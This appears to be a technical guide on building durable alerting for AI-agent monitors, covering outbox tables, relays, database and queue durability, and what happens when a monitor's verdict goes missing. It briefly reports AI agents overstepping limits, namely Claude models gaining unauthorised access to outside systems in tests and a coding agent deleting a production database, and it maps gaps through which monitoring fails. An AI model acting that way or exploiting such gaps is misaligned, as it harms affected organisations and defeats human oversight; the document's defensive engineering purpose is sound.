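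Flags can also arrive in a surge, as in an incident Pistillo and colleagues consider that produces 5,000 of them. A monitor that collects flags in memory and saves them in batches could lose much of such a surge in one crash, when the flags matter most. Saving each flag as it arises limits the loss to the flag being processed.

### Whether recording first delays urgent alerts

The pipeline's most urgent alerts have to wait for a database write, but the wait is short. Committing the write might take ten milliseconds, or a hundred if the database first copies it to another city.

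People take much longer to respond than a system takes to write a record. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident disclosed by OpenAI in which the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run was killed 2.5 hours after that. A ten-millisecond write would have lengthened the three minutes by about one part in 18,000, and the whole episode by about one part in a million. OpenAI's response was also quick compared with routine reviews, which Anthropic reports it almost always conducts within a week of the transcript.

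The objection is stronger when the notification goes to a program that stops the agent, since a program can act within milliseconds. But even the coding agent that deleted a production database took about nine seconds, roughly 900 times as long as the write. The pipeline can also send the stop command without waiting for the write to finish.

A write that never finishes is a more serious problem. The database may be down, its disk may be full, or another program may have locked the table. If the sender waits indefinitely for a commit, the alert never goes out, so the sender needs a time limit of perhaps two seconds and a fallback for when it expires.

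### When the record store is down

If the database is down, the pipeline should send the alert anyway. In the running example, a one-hour outage affects about eight flags. Holding them until the database recovered would delay each by half an hour on average, and nobody knows in advance how long an outage will last.

Before sending, the process should write the flag to a file on its own machine and force the file to disk. This file now records that a notification is due, so the retry process must read it as well as the database. When the database returns, a program copies the flag to it under the same flag ID and deletes the local copy only after the database has confirmed the commit. If the program crashes after the commit but before the deletion, it copies the flag again when it restarts, and the database checks the ID and keeps only one record. The same check prevents a duplicate when an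 earlier write exceeded the two-second limit but still succeeded.

The local file has to survive a restart, so it can't be kept on the temporary disks that many cloud programs run on. It also shouldn't depend on the equipment that has just failed. A file on the same storage network as the database, for example, would disappear with the database. Gray recommends keeping logs on several devices that fail independently.

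If the local disk has failed too, the sender should notify without a record and repeat the alert from memory until somebody acknowledges it. This is the notify-first order from the crash table, so a crash can still lose the flag, but it is better than staying silent until a disk recovers.

Alerts sent during an outage need more content than usual. OpenAI's software returns an error when a customer requests an alert whose record is missing or inaccessible, and an engineer who received only a flag ID during an outage would also be unable to look up the details. The fixed fields should include enough information for her to act on, such as the agent's name, the session and the type of action. They should also include a note that no central record exists yet, so that she doesn't dismiss the alert when her search finds nothing.

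### The flag record and the audit log

The flag record that the ordering rule requires serves a different purpose from the audit log that most companies running agents already keep of what the agents do. In the running example, the audit log gains 200,000 entries a day, one per action, and nobody changes an entry afterwards. The flag record gains 200 entries a day, and each one changes as the flag goes from unsent to sent to closed. The retry process reads the flag record every minute, while people read the audit log when they have a question about the past.

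The checklist for the EU's AI Act in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) illustrates that purpose. One item is whether the logs hold enough detail, such as timestamps and the model version, to reconstruct each event fully. Reconstruction helps someone who already knows there is an event to look for.

An incident can sit in a log for months before anyone learns of it, as happened in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began searching the transcripts of 141,006 test runs on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. The search found six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed. A fourth incident,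 from January, came to light only in August because the first search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

The tests in these cases ran without the monitoring that Anthropic usually applies to released models, so there was no alert to lose. The transcripts had recorded the break-ins, but no program was set up to notify a person. Anthropic concluded that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

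Security specialists have given alerting more prominence for similar reasons. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks web application security risks, called one category "Security Logging and Monitoring Failures" in its 2021 list. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A09:2025* gives the current name as "Logging & Alerting Failures". The commentary *The OWASP Top 10* supports the change because companies had often overlooked alerting.

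Even a closely watched audit log reveals some actions too late to prevent the damage. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes that several AI validators approve an agent's actions in advance, points out that by the time an operator learns of a deleted backup from an audit log, the data is gone.

An audit log could drive notifications if a program read every entry, saved its position, and moved on only after each notification was confirmed. The log would then serve the same purpose as the flag record and need the same guarantees, which audit logs often lack. Logging software commonly holds entries in memory before writing them and may drop some when it is busy. An investigator can usually tolerate missing entries, but here each one would mean an escalation that is never sent.

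Keeping both a flag record and an audit entry creates another dual write, since a crash can happen after one is saved and before the other. The pipeline should save the flag record first and let the retry process add any missing audit entry, which it can rebuild from the flag record within a minute. If only the audit entry survives, the flag waits until someone checks the audit log. The notification should go out even if the audit log is down.

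## Building the outbox and the relay

The outbox is a table of messages still to be sent, and it belongs in the same database as the data its messages describe. A separate program, the relay, reads the table, sends each message and marks it as sent. *Pattern: Transactional outbox* (Richardson, 2025) describes this design for ordinary business software, such as a shop that records an order and must also notify the warehouse. In an escalation pipeline, one transaction writes the flag and its outbox rows, so after a crash the database holds either all of them or none.

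### The tables and the transaction

The flags table has one row per flag, while the outbox has one row per destination for each flag. The invented company has three destinations: the paging service, a team chat channel and the audit log.

```
flags
  flag_id           random identifier
  action_id         the action that the monitor judged
  agent, session, action_type, severity
  flagged_at
  closed_at         empty until a reviewer closes the flag
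  closed_by         the reviewer's name

outbox
  flag_id
  destination       page, chat or audit log
  payload           the flag ID and a few fixed fields
  attempts          starts at 0
  next_attempt_at   starts at the current time
  sent_at           empty until the destination accepts the message
  last_error
```

When the monitor returns a verdict of suspicious, the pipeline runs a single transaction:

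```
begin
  insert the flag into flags
  insert (flag_id, page) into outbox
  insert (flag_id, chat) into outbox
  insert (flag_id, audit log) into outbox
commit
```

The main drawback Richardson lists is that a developer may forget to write the outbox row. The flag would then sit in the database unsent. A company can prevent this by letting only one function insert flags and having that function insert the outbox rows as well.

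Each flag gets a separate outbox row for each of the three destinations, so the relay can retry one destination without resending to the others. A single row would be simpler, but suppose the paging service accepts the message while the chat service is down. If the relay marks the row as sent, the chat message never goes out. If it leaves the row unsent, every retry pages the engineer again. With the retry delays given below, a two-hour chat outage would ring her phone 27 times for one flag.

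### The relay loop

```
repeat:
  in one transaction:
    row = the most overdue row (next_attempt_at <= now),
          skipping any row that another relay has locked
    row.attempts = row.attempts + 1
    row.next_attempt_at = now + delay(row.attempts)
  if there was no such row:
    sleep 5 seconds and start again
  send row.payload to row.destination, waiting at most 10 seconds
  if the destination accepted it:
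    row.sent_at = now
    row.next_attempt_at = follow_up(row)
  otherwise:
    row.last_error = what went wrong
```

The relay schedules the next attempt before it makes the current one. If it crashes before it fills in `sent_at`, the row comes due again without anyone having to notice the crash or clean up after it.

The delay between retries starts at 30 seconds and doubles after each failure, up to a limit of five minutes. The increase keeps a service from being flooded with retries as it comes back from an outage. Without the limit, the tenth delay would be more than four hours, and a flag could wait that long after the service had recovered. There is no maximum number of attempts.

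The `follow_up` function determines whether and when to resend a message after its destination has accepted it. For the chat channel and the audit log it returns nothing, because one accepted copy is enough. For a page it returns a time 15 minutes ahead, unless a reviewer has closed the flag. Closing a flag also clears the next attempt on its page row, in the same transaction that records the reviewer's name.

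Running two relays protects against one failing, but they must not both send the same message. According to PgQueuer's *Row Locking & FOR UPDATE SKIP LOCKED*, the documentation of a PostgreSQL job queue, two programs selecting the next row with an ordinary query will both get the same one. PostgreSQL's SKIP LOCKED option makes the second program skip the row that the first has locked. The lock lasts only for the short transaction that claims the row. After that, the new `next_attempt_at` prevents other relays from claiming the row for at least 30 seconds, longer than the ten seconds allowed for sending.

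Each destination should also have its own relay. If the chat service hangs and 30 chat messages are due, a shared relay would spend ten seconds on each, and a page could wait five minutes behind them.

### Polling the table or reading the commit log

This relay polls, meaning it checks the database at regular intervals for anything that is due. It could instead read the commit log, where the database records every change, and respond as soon as an outbox row appears. This is called change data capture. arc42 lists extra queries and extra delay as drawbacks of polling, and says that reading the log reduces both but ties the relay to the database's replication protocol.

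In the running example, polling uses few resources and adds little delay. An idle relay that polls every five seconds makes 17,280 queries a day and delays the average alert by 2.5 seconds. With an index on `next_attempt_at`, those queries put very little load on the database. *sAirflow* (2024), which moved a job scheduler to Amazon's cloud, found that Amazon's log-reading service typically took 1 to 1.5 seconds to deliver a change. Switching to log reading would therefore save the company about a second per alert, while its reviewers take 11 minutes on average to start on a flag.

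In *The Transactional Outbox Pattern*, a course for Confluent, Waldron also warns that an outbox may get a new row for every write to the database, and that some databases handle the constant inserting and deleting badly. He suggests marking rows instead of deleting them. This load matters for systems with many writes, but the invented company adds only 600 outbox rows a day.

PostgreSQL keeps old log files until the log reader has confirmed them. If the reader stops, these files can eventually fill the server's disk, and then the database can't record new flags. Posts on morling.dev, a software engineering blog, cover how to prevent this build-up and how to carry the reader's position over to a replica, which PostgreSQL 17 made easier. A reader that loses its position may also be unable to start again from the beginning, because such logs usually don't hold the full history. *DBLog* (Andreakis,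 2020) describes how Netflix handles this by mixing log entries with rows selected directly from the tables.

Log reading also keeps the two separate writes that made the outbox necessary. *Machine-Checked Dual-Write Recovery from a Commit Log* (2026) points out that it only moves them to the relay, which has to send a message and then save its position in the log, so a crash between the two still causes a duplicate.

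The bigger problem for escalations is that a log contains only changes. If a page fails at 02:10 and should be resent at 02:15, nothing changes in the database at 02:15, so the log has no entry to trigger the retry. The relay would still need a timer or a poll for retries. Log reading is worthwhile when thousands of messages go out each second and nearly all succeed on the first attempt, but a company with 200 flags a day should poll.

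### Relays that skip, block or delete rows

Some relays store the highest row number they have handled and fetch every row above it, instead of keeping a status on each row. A post by Precision Nutrition's engineers (2020) describes such a loop, in which each reader selects events whose ID is greater than the last one it read.

PostgreSQL assigns row numbers before transactions commit, so the relay can miss a flag. Suppose two flags arrive almost together and get rows 101 and 102, and row 102 commits first. The relay reads only row 102, sends it, and records 102 as the last row sent. When row 101 commits, the relay skips it because it now queries only for rows above 102. Nobody gets an alert for row 101, and no component reports an error. In 2010, a user of a PostgreSQL mailing list described the same fault in a reporting system, where event 5000 could commit before event 4999 and the system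 would then skip 4999 forever.

At the running example's normal pace, a test would almost never find this. If each transaction stays open for 50 milliseconds and the relay polls every five seconds, polls catch 1 percent of the year's 73,000 transactions, or 730, while they are open. A flag is overtaken only if another also arrives within those 50 milliseconds, which has a chance of about 1 in 8,600, so the company would lose less than one flag a decade. But if an incident produces 5,000 flags in ten minutes, polls would catch about 50 open transactions. If a later row has already committed in one case in ten, the relay loses five flags during the incident.

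Dudycz (2022), in *How Postgres sequences issues can impact your messaging guarantees*, compares several fixes. Issuing numbers from a single locked counter leaves no gaps, but it makes every writer wait for the one before, and he found the slowdown unacceptable for an outbox. A relay can also check for gaps and wait to see whether they fill, but this is hard to write correctly because a cancelled transaction leaves a permanent gap. He prefers to store each row's transaction ID and have the relay read only rows whose transactions are older than every transaction still running. The relay must then track its position by transaction ID as well, because filtering on the row number can still lose a message. morling.dev's *Revisiting the Outbox Pattern* recommends the same basic idea.

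The relay loop above avoids the problem more simply, by selecting rows that are due and ignoring their numbers. If row 101 commits late, it is still due at the next poll. Dudycz's method is useful when several independent readers share one table and each has to remember its own place.

A relay that must send messages in order can also get stuck. In Richardson's general pattern, messages must go out in the order the service produced them, since a warehouse shouldn't receive a cancellation before the order it cancels. If the destination always rejects one row because its payload is malformed, such a relay retries that row forever and never reaches the rows behind it. Flags don't need this ordering. A flag about one agent makes sense even if an earlier flag about another hasn't gone out, so the relay can postpone a failing row and go on to the next.

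The malformed row still needs attention. Cursa's online course *Outbox Pattern and Logical Replication for Reliable Pipelines* advises moving a message to a separate table after a certain number of attempts and alerting somebody. In an escalation pipeline, that alert can't rely on the path that has just failed. It should go to a different destination in the bare form, with only a flag ID, and the original row should stay due.

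Clean-up jobs can delete flags that nobody has received. The course also suggests archiving sent rows on a schedule, or dividing the outbox by date and dropping old sections. Dropping a section removes every row in it, including any still unsent. A job that deletes everything up to the last row sent has the same flaw as the relay that skips row 101. A safe job deletes an outbox row only if the relay has nothing left to send for it and a reviewer has closed the flag. The invented company could also do without a clean-up job, since 219,000 small outbox rows a year take very little space.

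### Databases that forget a commit

Many companies keep a replica of their database on another server and switch to it when the main server fails, but the replica may be slightly behind. According to Percona's *PostgreSQL synchronous_commit options and Synchronous Standby Replication*, PostgreSQL transactions wait only for the main server's own disk unless an administrator has named a replica that must confirm them too. A flag recorded just before the switch can therefore be lost along with its outbox rows.

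If flags and failures are unrelated, switching to a replica that is one second behind loses a flag in about 1 of 430 switches. To prevent this, the administrator can require at least one replica to confirm each commit before it succeeds. The company then needs at least two replicas, because if it had only one, that replica's failure would stop the database from recording anything.

The replica may also lack a recent "sent" mark, but that only produces a duplicate alert. If the pipeline numbers its flags in sequence, a replica that never received flag 5012 could give that number to the next flag. A paging service that has already received 5012 might then discard the new alert as a repeat. Random flag IDs avoid this.

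The database can also lose a commit without any switch. PostgreSQL can be set to confirm commits before they reach the disk. The delay can then be up to three times an interval that Percona gives as 200 milliseconds by default, so a crash can erase about the last 0.6 seconds of what PostgreSQL's documentation calls "allegedly-committed" transactions. The safe setting is the default, according to EnterpriseDB's *synchronous_commit v18*, but an administrator may have changed it to speed up another program that uses the same database. The pipeline can set the safe value for its own transactions.

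The defaults of other databases are also worth checking. In *MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2*, Kingsbury (2026) tested a database that copies each transaction to several servers. Kingsbury runs Jepsen, a project that deliberately crashes servers and cuts networks to test whether databases and queues meet their stated guarantees. MariaDB's documentation recommended a setting under which Galera confirms transactions before they are on disk, on the grounds that a failed server can recover from the others. When all the servers crashed at about the same time, the cluster regularly lost confirmed transactions.

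Changing the setting made such losses much rarer, but in one run that combined crashes with network faults, the cluster still lost about 19 seconds of writes to four rows. The loss took hours of testing to produce, and Kingsbury thinks it unlikely to affect production users. MariaDB's bug tracker lists the fault as unresolved, under the title *Galera - Write loss with process crashes and network partitions*. A company that can choose its database has little reason to keep its flags in this one.

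### What can happen after a queue accepts the message

In larger companies, the relay often passes messages to a queue, and another program takes them and calls the paging service. The relay marks a row as sent when the queue accepts the message, so from then on the queue's durability matters as much as the database's.

Kingsbury's *NATS 2.12.1* (2025) found that NATS, a popular messaging system, could lose messages it had already acknowledged. Its JetStream component is meant to provide at-least-once delivery, and its documentation said that any acknowledged message had been stored. By default, however, JetStream acknowledged messages immediately and forced them to disk only every two minutes. In one simulated power failure, it lost 131,418 of 930,005 acknowledged messages, about 30 seconds' worth.

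JetStream keeps copies of each message on several servers, and its default setting relies on those servers not failing together. Kingsbury shows that one operating-system crash, combined with delays or pauses, can be enough to lose messages. Suppose two servers in a three-server cluster hold a message in memory, which is the majority needed to acknowledge it. One of the two loses power and restarts without the message. It can then form a majority with the third server, which never had the message, and the two continue without it. In version 2.12.1, process crashes, pauses and simple network splits alone caused no losses, but damaged files did. In one run, errors confined to a minority of the servers' data files caused the cluster to lose 679,153 of 1,367,069 acknowledged messages.

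Twigg (2025), in *Jepsen: NATS 2.12.1*, replied for Synadia, the company behind NATS. He defended the two-minute default as a trade between speed and durability that suits replicated or short-lived data, and said Synadia would clarify the documentation and work on recovering damaged files. He also pointed to a setting that forces every message to disk. *sync_interval*, in the NATS 2.14 documentation, confirms that the value "always" does this and warns that it lowers throughput. Kingsbury quotes an earlier page that put the reduced rate at a few hundred messages a second. At that rate, the invented company could write a full day's 600 outbox messages in a few seconds, so it should choose "always".

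Even with the right setting, the software may not apply it everywhere. The August 2026 changelog *nats-io/nats-server v2.14.6* includes a fix for a data-compaction routine that did not apply "always". Companies still on version 2.12 have to upgrade to get later fixes, since NATS's *Find release information* lists that version as end-of-life. By default, Kafka also acknowledges messages before forcing them to disk, as Kingsbury notes.

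A queue can also lose a message it has stored safely. Most queues delete messages after a set period, often a few days. If the program that calls the paging service stops on Friday evening before a long weekend, a queue with a three-day limit starts deleting that evening's flags on Monday evening.

Retry limits do more damage in practice because they take effect within minutes. Many queues can move a message to a dead-letter queue after a program has failed to process it several times. If the limit is five attempts, 30 seconds apart, a paging outage of just over two minutes moves every waiting alert there. The main queue is then empty and looks healthy on a dashboard. A dead-letter queue suits a shop that wants an engineer to examine malformed orders on a weekday morning, but if nobody is responsible for reading it, every flag in it is lost without anyone noticing.

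If the queue loses a page, lets it expire or sets it aside, the flag stays open in the database and the relay makes the follow-up attempt in the outbox, sending another copy 15 minutes later. This doesn't help chat and audit messages, which the relay stops retrying once they are accepted. It also fails for pages if the next copy runs into the same problem, as it would with a wrong phone number.

The pipeline may not need a queue. Queues absorb bursts and let many programs share work, but a relay that handles 200 flags a day can call the paging service directly, so nobody has to check a queue's settings.

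### Two-phase commit, a shared log and workflow engines

Two-phase commit lets one transaction span two systems. A coordinator first sends each system a request to prepare the change. Each system writes the change to disk and guarantees that it can commit the change later. Once both have confirmed, the coordinator sends the instruction to commit. If either system rejects the request, the coordinator cancels the change on both.

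Two-phase commit is a poor fit for sending alerts. Richardson rules it out because the database or the messaging system may not support it, and because it ties the two together even when they do. If the paging system took part, the pipeline couldn't record a flag while that system was down. If the coordinator crashes after both systems have promised to commit, they have to keep the affected data locked until it returns. A phone call also can't be prepared and later cancelled.

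Two-phase commit is better than an outbox when both systems are databases that support it and a change must never appear in only one of them, even briefly. For example, a company might store flags in one database and agents' spending limits in another, and require that a flag never appears without a frozen limit.

Another approach is for the monitor's software to make a single write, to a durable log. The flags database, the pager and the audit log each read the durable log and save their own positions in it, so the monitor's software never has to keep two writes consistent. arc42 describes a version called event sourcing, which makes the log the primary record but requires a new way of storing data. Waldron thinks the outbox is often easier to manage than event sourcing.

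The log is the better choice when many programs need every verdict, including the clear ones, or when investigators want to replay past verdicts through a new program. Volume alone is a weak reason to choose it. Anthropic's monitors flag 100,000 transcripts a week, or about one every six seconds, which an ordinary database can easily record. The log has the same weaknesses as relays that remember only a position. One message that always fails blocks the reader unless the reader sets it aside, and a retry at 02:15 needs a separate timer. The log may also delete messages before a stopped reader returns.

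Workflow engines save the result of each step of a program, so after a crash another machine can continue from the last saved step. They suit escalations with several timed waits, such as one that pages the on-call engineer, waits ten minutes, pages her deputy, and keeps the agent stopped until one of them answers. A plain outbox can handle these escalations too, but the developer has to write the logic for every wait.

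*Resume Means Resume* (2026) tested DBOS, one such engine, on a workflow that paused for a human decision. The test killed the program during the pause, after DBOS had saved the first step's result. A new process resumed the workflow, and an independent ledger showed that the first step had taken effect only once. DBOS took 2.9 to 5.0 times as long to respond to the decision as the simpler method of saving progress used for comparison, but this matters little if the response still takes well under a second or two.

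The crash in that test came after the engine had saved the step. A crash just before the save could have made the step run twice. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running AI agents, cites the documentation of another engine, Dapr Workflow, which says that steps involving outside work can run more than once and should be idempotent. *Agent Mesh* (2026) adds that an engine's exactly-once effects depend on identifiers that developers attach to each step in advance. It found that agents duplicated actions because they make up their operations as they go. An escalation has only a few steps, all known in advance, so developers can use the flag ID as the identifier.

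Workflow engines can also lose work. Jepsen tested Orkes Conductor, a commercial engine, and found three faults that could make it abandon an acknowledged workflow, forget it, or mark it as completed without running it. Version 5.5.6 fixed all three. Orkes published its own account in October 2026, including the issues that were still unresolved.

PostHog's *Workflow "Wait until condition" steps silently failing* (2026) describes a similar failure in production. PostHog, which makes product analytics software, found that its system was rewriting the IDs of paused workflows and then treating some of those workflows as duplicates when they resumed. The system skipped their remaining steps and showed them to customers as completed. PostHog took 23 days to detect the fault. Its tests had covered the duplicate check and the job queue separately, but not a workflow's full path from the engine through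 the queue and back.

Recording a flag in the database and then starting a workflow in a separate engine is another dual write, which can be fixed with an outbox row whose destination is the engine. A company that already runs a workflow engine can sensibly combine it with an outbox, while one that doesn't can start with two tables and a relay.

### PagerDuty's outage of 28 August 2025

PagerDuty runs the kind of paging service that a pipeline sends its alerts to, and it uses an outbox internally. Its *August 28 Kafka Outages* (2025) explains how the service failed twice in one day.

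The cause was a feature for tracking how customers used their API keys, the credentials that identify their software. It was meant to record each request in Kafka through one shared producer, the component that sends messages, but a programming error made it create a new producer for every request. Kafka keeps information about each producer in memory, and at the peak it was tracking nearly 4.2 million extra producers an hour, 84 times the normal number of new ones. PagerDuty had released the feature to 1 percent of traffic on 21 August and to 25 percent by the end of 27 August.

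At 03:53 UTC on 28 August, a Kafka server ran out of memory. Engineers suspected faulty hardware, added servers and removed the failing one. Then other servers ran out of memory too. The engineers doubled the memory available to Kafka and restarted the servers one by one, and all services were back to normal by 10:10. The feature's owners didn't know it had caused the outage and raised it to 75 percent of traffic. Kafka failed again at 16:38. This time the engineers knew the remedy and limited the main impact to about 50 minutes. They then identified the feature and switched it off.

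Customers could still act on their incidents during the outages, although some requests failed. PagerDuty's software recorded each change and placed a message about it in the outbox. The relay couldn't reach Kafka, so the messages waited there until Kafka recovered and then went out. PagerDuty credits the outbox with preserving them. The wait created a large backlog, and during a 209-minute period about 23 percent of notifications were at least five minutes late. PagerDuty dropped none of the notifications completely. Some chat messages went out twice, as expected with at-least-once delivery, and the chat problems lasted more than eight hours.

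New events from customers' systems had no such protection. PagerDuty's servers had to place them in Kafka before accepting them, so the servers returned errors when Kafka was down. At the peak, PagerDuty rejected about 95 percent of the events sent to its API, and the rejections lasted 38 minutes.

The report states that "No previously accepted events or data were lost", but its table of effects lists dropped webhooks, as well as delayed or dropped events for Jira, ServiceNow, Salesforce and Zendesk, which customers use to manage tickets and clients. According to the table, PagerDuty also failed to process less than 1 percent of emailed events. The statement may be correct for the incoming events that PagerDuty had stored, since a webhook is an outgoing copy of something it still holds. But a company whose reviewers learn of flags from Jira tickets could have missed one, even though PagerDuty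 had the data. The report separately mentions data loss in a tool for processing Kafka's messages, which engineers had to repair by running old scripts.

PagerDuty's own engineers received 19 high-urgency pages during the incident. Eighteen concerned webhooks, and these obscured the errors in the core API. A relay that raised an alarm for every row it failed to send would overwhelm its operators in the same way, so it should raise one alarm per destination. Customers saw nothing about the outage on PagerDuty's public status page for the first two hours because the automatic updates had failed.

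An outbox protects only the messages stored in it. PagerDuty's outbox could not protect an event that its servers had rejected, so the sender needs an outbox too.

In the running example, about five flags arrive in 38 minutes. If the peak rejection rate had lasted throughout, PagerDuty would have rejected nearly all of them at the first attempt. A pipeline that sends each alert once and ignores the error would have lost the rejected flags. The relay described here would have retried them. If a flag had been raised as the rejections began, the relay would have sent it again after 30 seconds, then at growing intervals. Even with a 5 percent chance of success on each attempt, the flag would have had a 43 percent chance of getting through before the rejections stopped, if the attempts were independent. If it had not got through by then, PagerDuty would have accepted it on the twelfth attempt,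 42 and a half minutes after the first.

If the monitor runs on a different machine from the flags database, the database can also fail to accept the monitor's verdicts. The monitor's machine then needs the same kind of local file that protects flags during a database outage.

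## Actions without a verdict, and what the agent may do meanwhile

If an action never gets a verdict, there is no flag to store in the outbox, so the pipeline has to rely on a record of the action itself. The company also has to decide what its agents may do while they wait for a verdict, because if the monitor is down for an hour, the agents either stop or run unmonitored.

### How a verdict goes missing

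Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a second model, the classifier, judges actions before they run. Anthropic's error reference for Claude Code lists many ways the classifier can fail to reach a verdict. The request can time out, the connection can fail, or the reply can be in a form Claude Code can't parse. Before version 2.1.216, an expired login token made every classifier request fail until somebody refreshed the token.

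The monitor can also fail while the agent keeps running normally. Claude Code's classifier often runs on a different model from the agent, and Anthropic tracks capacity separately for each model, so one can be overloaded when the other isn't.

Some failures depend on what the agent has been doing. A long session can exceed the amount of text the classifier can read at once. A separate safety filter can block the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation, and retrying doesn't help because the same text triggers the filter again. Missing verdicts, like crashes, therefore come disproportionately from the sessions a company has most reason to check.

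Careless code can treat a missing verdict as a verdict of "clear". Suppose a program searches the monitor's reply for the word "suspicious" and lets the action pass if the word is absent. An empty reply, an error page and a reply cut off before that word would all count as clear. The program should accept only replies in an exact format and record anything else as no verdict.

A monitor can also give a verdict on a transcript that is missing something important. If a user tells Claude Code not to push any code until she has looked at it, the classifier blocks pushes. But according to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, the classifier re-reads that instruction from the transcript at each check, and the instruction can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. The classifier might then clear a push that the user forbade. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that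 needs a hard guarantee.

### Telemetry that never reaches the monitor

Some monitors learn of actions through telemetry, the records that software produces about its own operation. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for telemetry, calls the record of one operation a span. Its software holds spans in memory and exports them in batches. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variable Specification* gives a default buffer of 2,048 spans, a maximum batch of 512, and an export every five seconds, or every second for log records. By default, an export times out after 30 seconds.

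Once the buffer is full, the software drops spans, according to OpenTelemetry's *Struct BatchSpanProcessorOptions*, which documents the C++ version. In the running example, agents take 2.3 actions a second. If exports stall and all spans share one buffer, it fills in about 15 minutes at one span per action, or 90 seconds at ten. A crash loses any spans still in memory, possibly those for the last 12 actions, including the one that caused the crash.

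An older version of OpenTelemetry's *batch_span_processor.go* has a setting, BlockOnQueueFull, for programs that shouldn't drop spans. When it is on, a full buffer can slow the agent down.

Many companies also run the OpenTelemetry Collector, a separate program that receives telemetry and forwards it. According to OpenTelemetry's *Resiliency*, the Collector retries a failed export for up to five minutes by default and then drops the oldest data. It also drops new data when its queue is full, and a crash erases the queue unless an administrator has turned on disk storage. Disk storage doesn't remove the retry limit. With these defaults, a monitor unreachable for an hour would miss up to 8,300 actions in the running example, including about eight that would have been flagged.

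The monitor should therefore take its work from a durable table, and telemetry can be left for debugging.

### The awaiting-verdict row and the sweeper

The software that runs the agent writes a row to this table before each action. A separate program, the sweeper, looks for rows whose verdict is overdue.

```
before an action runs:
  insert into actions:
    action_id, session, action_type, input
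    verdict        = awaiting
    attempts       = 1
    verdict_due_at = now + 60 seconds
  commit, then call the monitor

when the monitor replies, in one transaction:
  if suspicious:
    set verdict = suspicious
    insert a flag and its outbox rows,
      or add the verdict to the action's existing flag
  if clear, and the row is still awaiting:
    set verdict = clear

every 10 seconds, for each awaiting row past verdict_due_at:
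  if attempts < 3:
    add 1 to attempts, set verdict_due_at = now + 60 seconds
    call the monitor again
  otherwise:
    set verdict = missing
    insert a flag with the reason "no verdict", and its outbox rows
```

The sweeper repeats only the monitor's judgement, never the action. Repeating the judgement takes little more than another model call, but repeating an action such as a payment could cost a lot of money.

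The first call may only have been slow, so two verdicts can arrive for one action, and they may disagree because a language model can judge the same input differently each time. In the code above, a suspicious verdict stands regardless of arrival order, because a clear verdict can change only a row that is still awaiting one.

If the process crashes after writing the row but before running the action, the monitor will judge an action that never ran. At worst, a reviewer spends five minutes on it. If the process ran the action before writing the row, a crash between the two could leave the action with no record.

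The `input` field has to contain everything the monitor needs, or point to a fixed position in a transcript that the agent can't edit. Otherwise a late check could judge a different version of events. An ordinary database can easily handle the extra two or three rows a second, and the company can delete rows with a clear verdict after a month or so.

The rule that a missing verdict becomes a flag needs one refinement. If the monitor is down 0.1 percent of the time, an average of 200 actions a day miss their first verdict, as many as the monitor normally flags. If each became a separate flag, normal and new flags together would average 16.7 an hour. One reviewer can handle 12, so the queue would grow without limit.

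When the monitor is failing on every action, the sweeper should raise one flag for the outage, stop counting attempts, and keep trying until the monitor recovers. It should flag an action individually only when the monitor repeatedly fails to judge that action while judging others normally, for example because the conversation triggers a safety filter. In that case, Claude Code tells the agent that the missing verdict isn't a judgement on the action and to continue with other tasks. That is reasonable when a user is watching, but in an unattended pipeline a person should look at the session.

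### Block, hold or proceed

Before a verdict arrives, the company can follow one of three policies. It can block the action until the monitor clears it. It can let the action run and hold the session (keep it stopped) if the monitor flags the action. Or it can let the agent proceed and have a reviewer look at any flag afterwards.

Before the verdict, the pipeline can identify the type of action the agent wants to take, but not whether it is suspicious. Whether the agent waits should therefore depend on how easily someone could undo the action. Once there is a flag, whether the agent may continue depends partly on the flag's severity.

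| Type of action | Before the verdict | After a flag | While the monitor is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, such as an edit to the agent's own copy of a file | Runs | Hold the session if severe, otherwise let it continue | Runs, and the sweeper gets a verdict later |
| Possible to undo with effort, such as a change to a shared setting | Runs | Hold the session | Runs for the first few minutes, then waits |
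| Impossible to undo, such as sending customer data outside the company | Waits | Stays blocked until a reviewer decides | Waits |

The type isn't always obvious from the command. A command that deletes the folder a variable points to could remove a scratch folder or a year's work. Claude Code's classifier blocks forced deletions of this kind when the conversation doesn't establish what the variable refers to, and clears the block once the exact path is known. Other pipelines can likewise treat an action as irreversible if they can't classify it.

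A company can often delay an irreversible action without stopping the work that leads up to it. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for evaluating business agents, gives the example of an agent that prepares a $75,000 payment but can't send it until someone with enough authority approves. The framework also accepts lighter evidence for agents whose mistakes have few consequences.

OpenAI's pause-and-alert monitor for its long-running internal model follows the hold policy. When it finds signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the session continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version conservative and has since tuned it to cause fewer unnecessary interruptions. The user is a convenient reviewer because she knows what she asked for. But she also wants the task finished, so a company may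 prefer a different reviewer for severe flags.

A hold comes too late to prevent the flagged action, and possibly the next few. If a verdict takes ten seconds and the agent acts every two seconds, the agent will act about five more times before the verdict arrives. The hold should not depend on a message reaching the agent's software, so the transaction that records the flag can mark the session as held, and the software can check for that mark before every action.

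### What published tools do without a verdict

Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents both let low-risk actions through without review. Claude Code doesn't send file reads or most edits in the working directory to its classifier. OpenAI's Codex reviews only actions that would leave its sandbox, the restricted environment where it runs commands. OpenAI says its own Codex settings let routine work continue but still stop the agent at higher-risk actions.

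If Anthropic's server is reviewing the session and returns no verdict on an action that needs one, Claude Code denies the action. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it stops the agent's turn, although some denials don't count towards the ten. An interactive user sees a warning, and an unattended run ends with an error. Before version 2.1.280, Claude Code denied these actions but didn't stop the turn, so an agent could keep trying for as long as the outage lasted.

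Claude Code handles some other failures differently. In an interactive session, it prompts the user to approve an action if the conversation is too long for the classifier and can't be shortened. This may be a weaker check than the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review in the company's tests.

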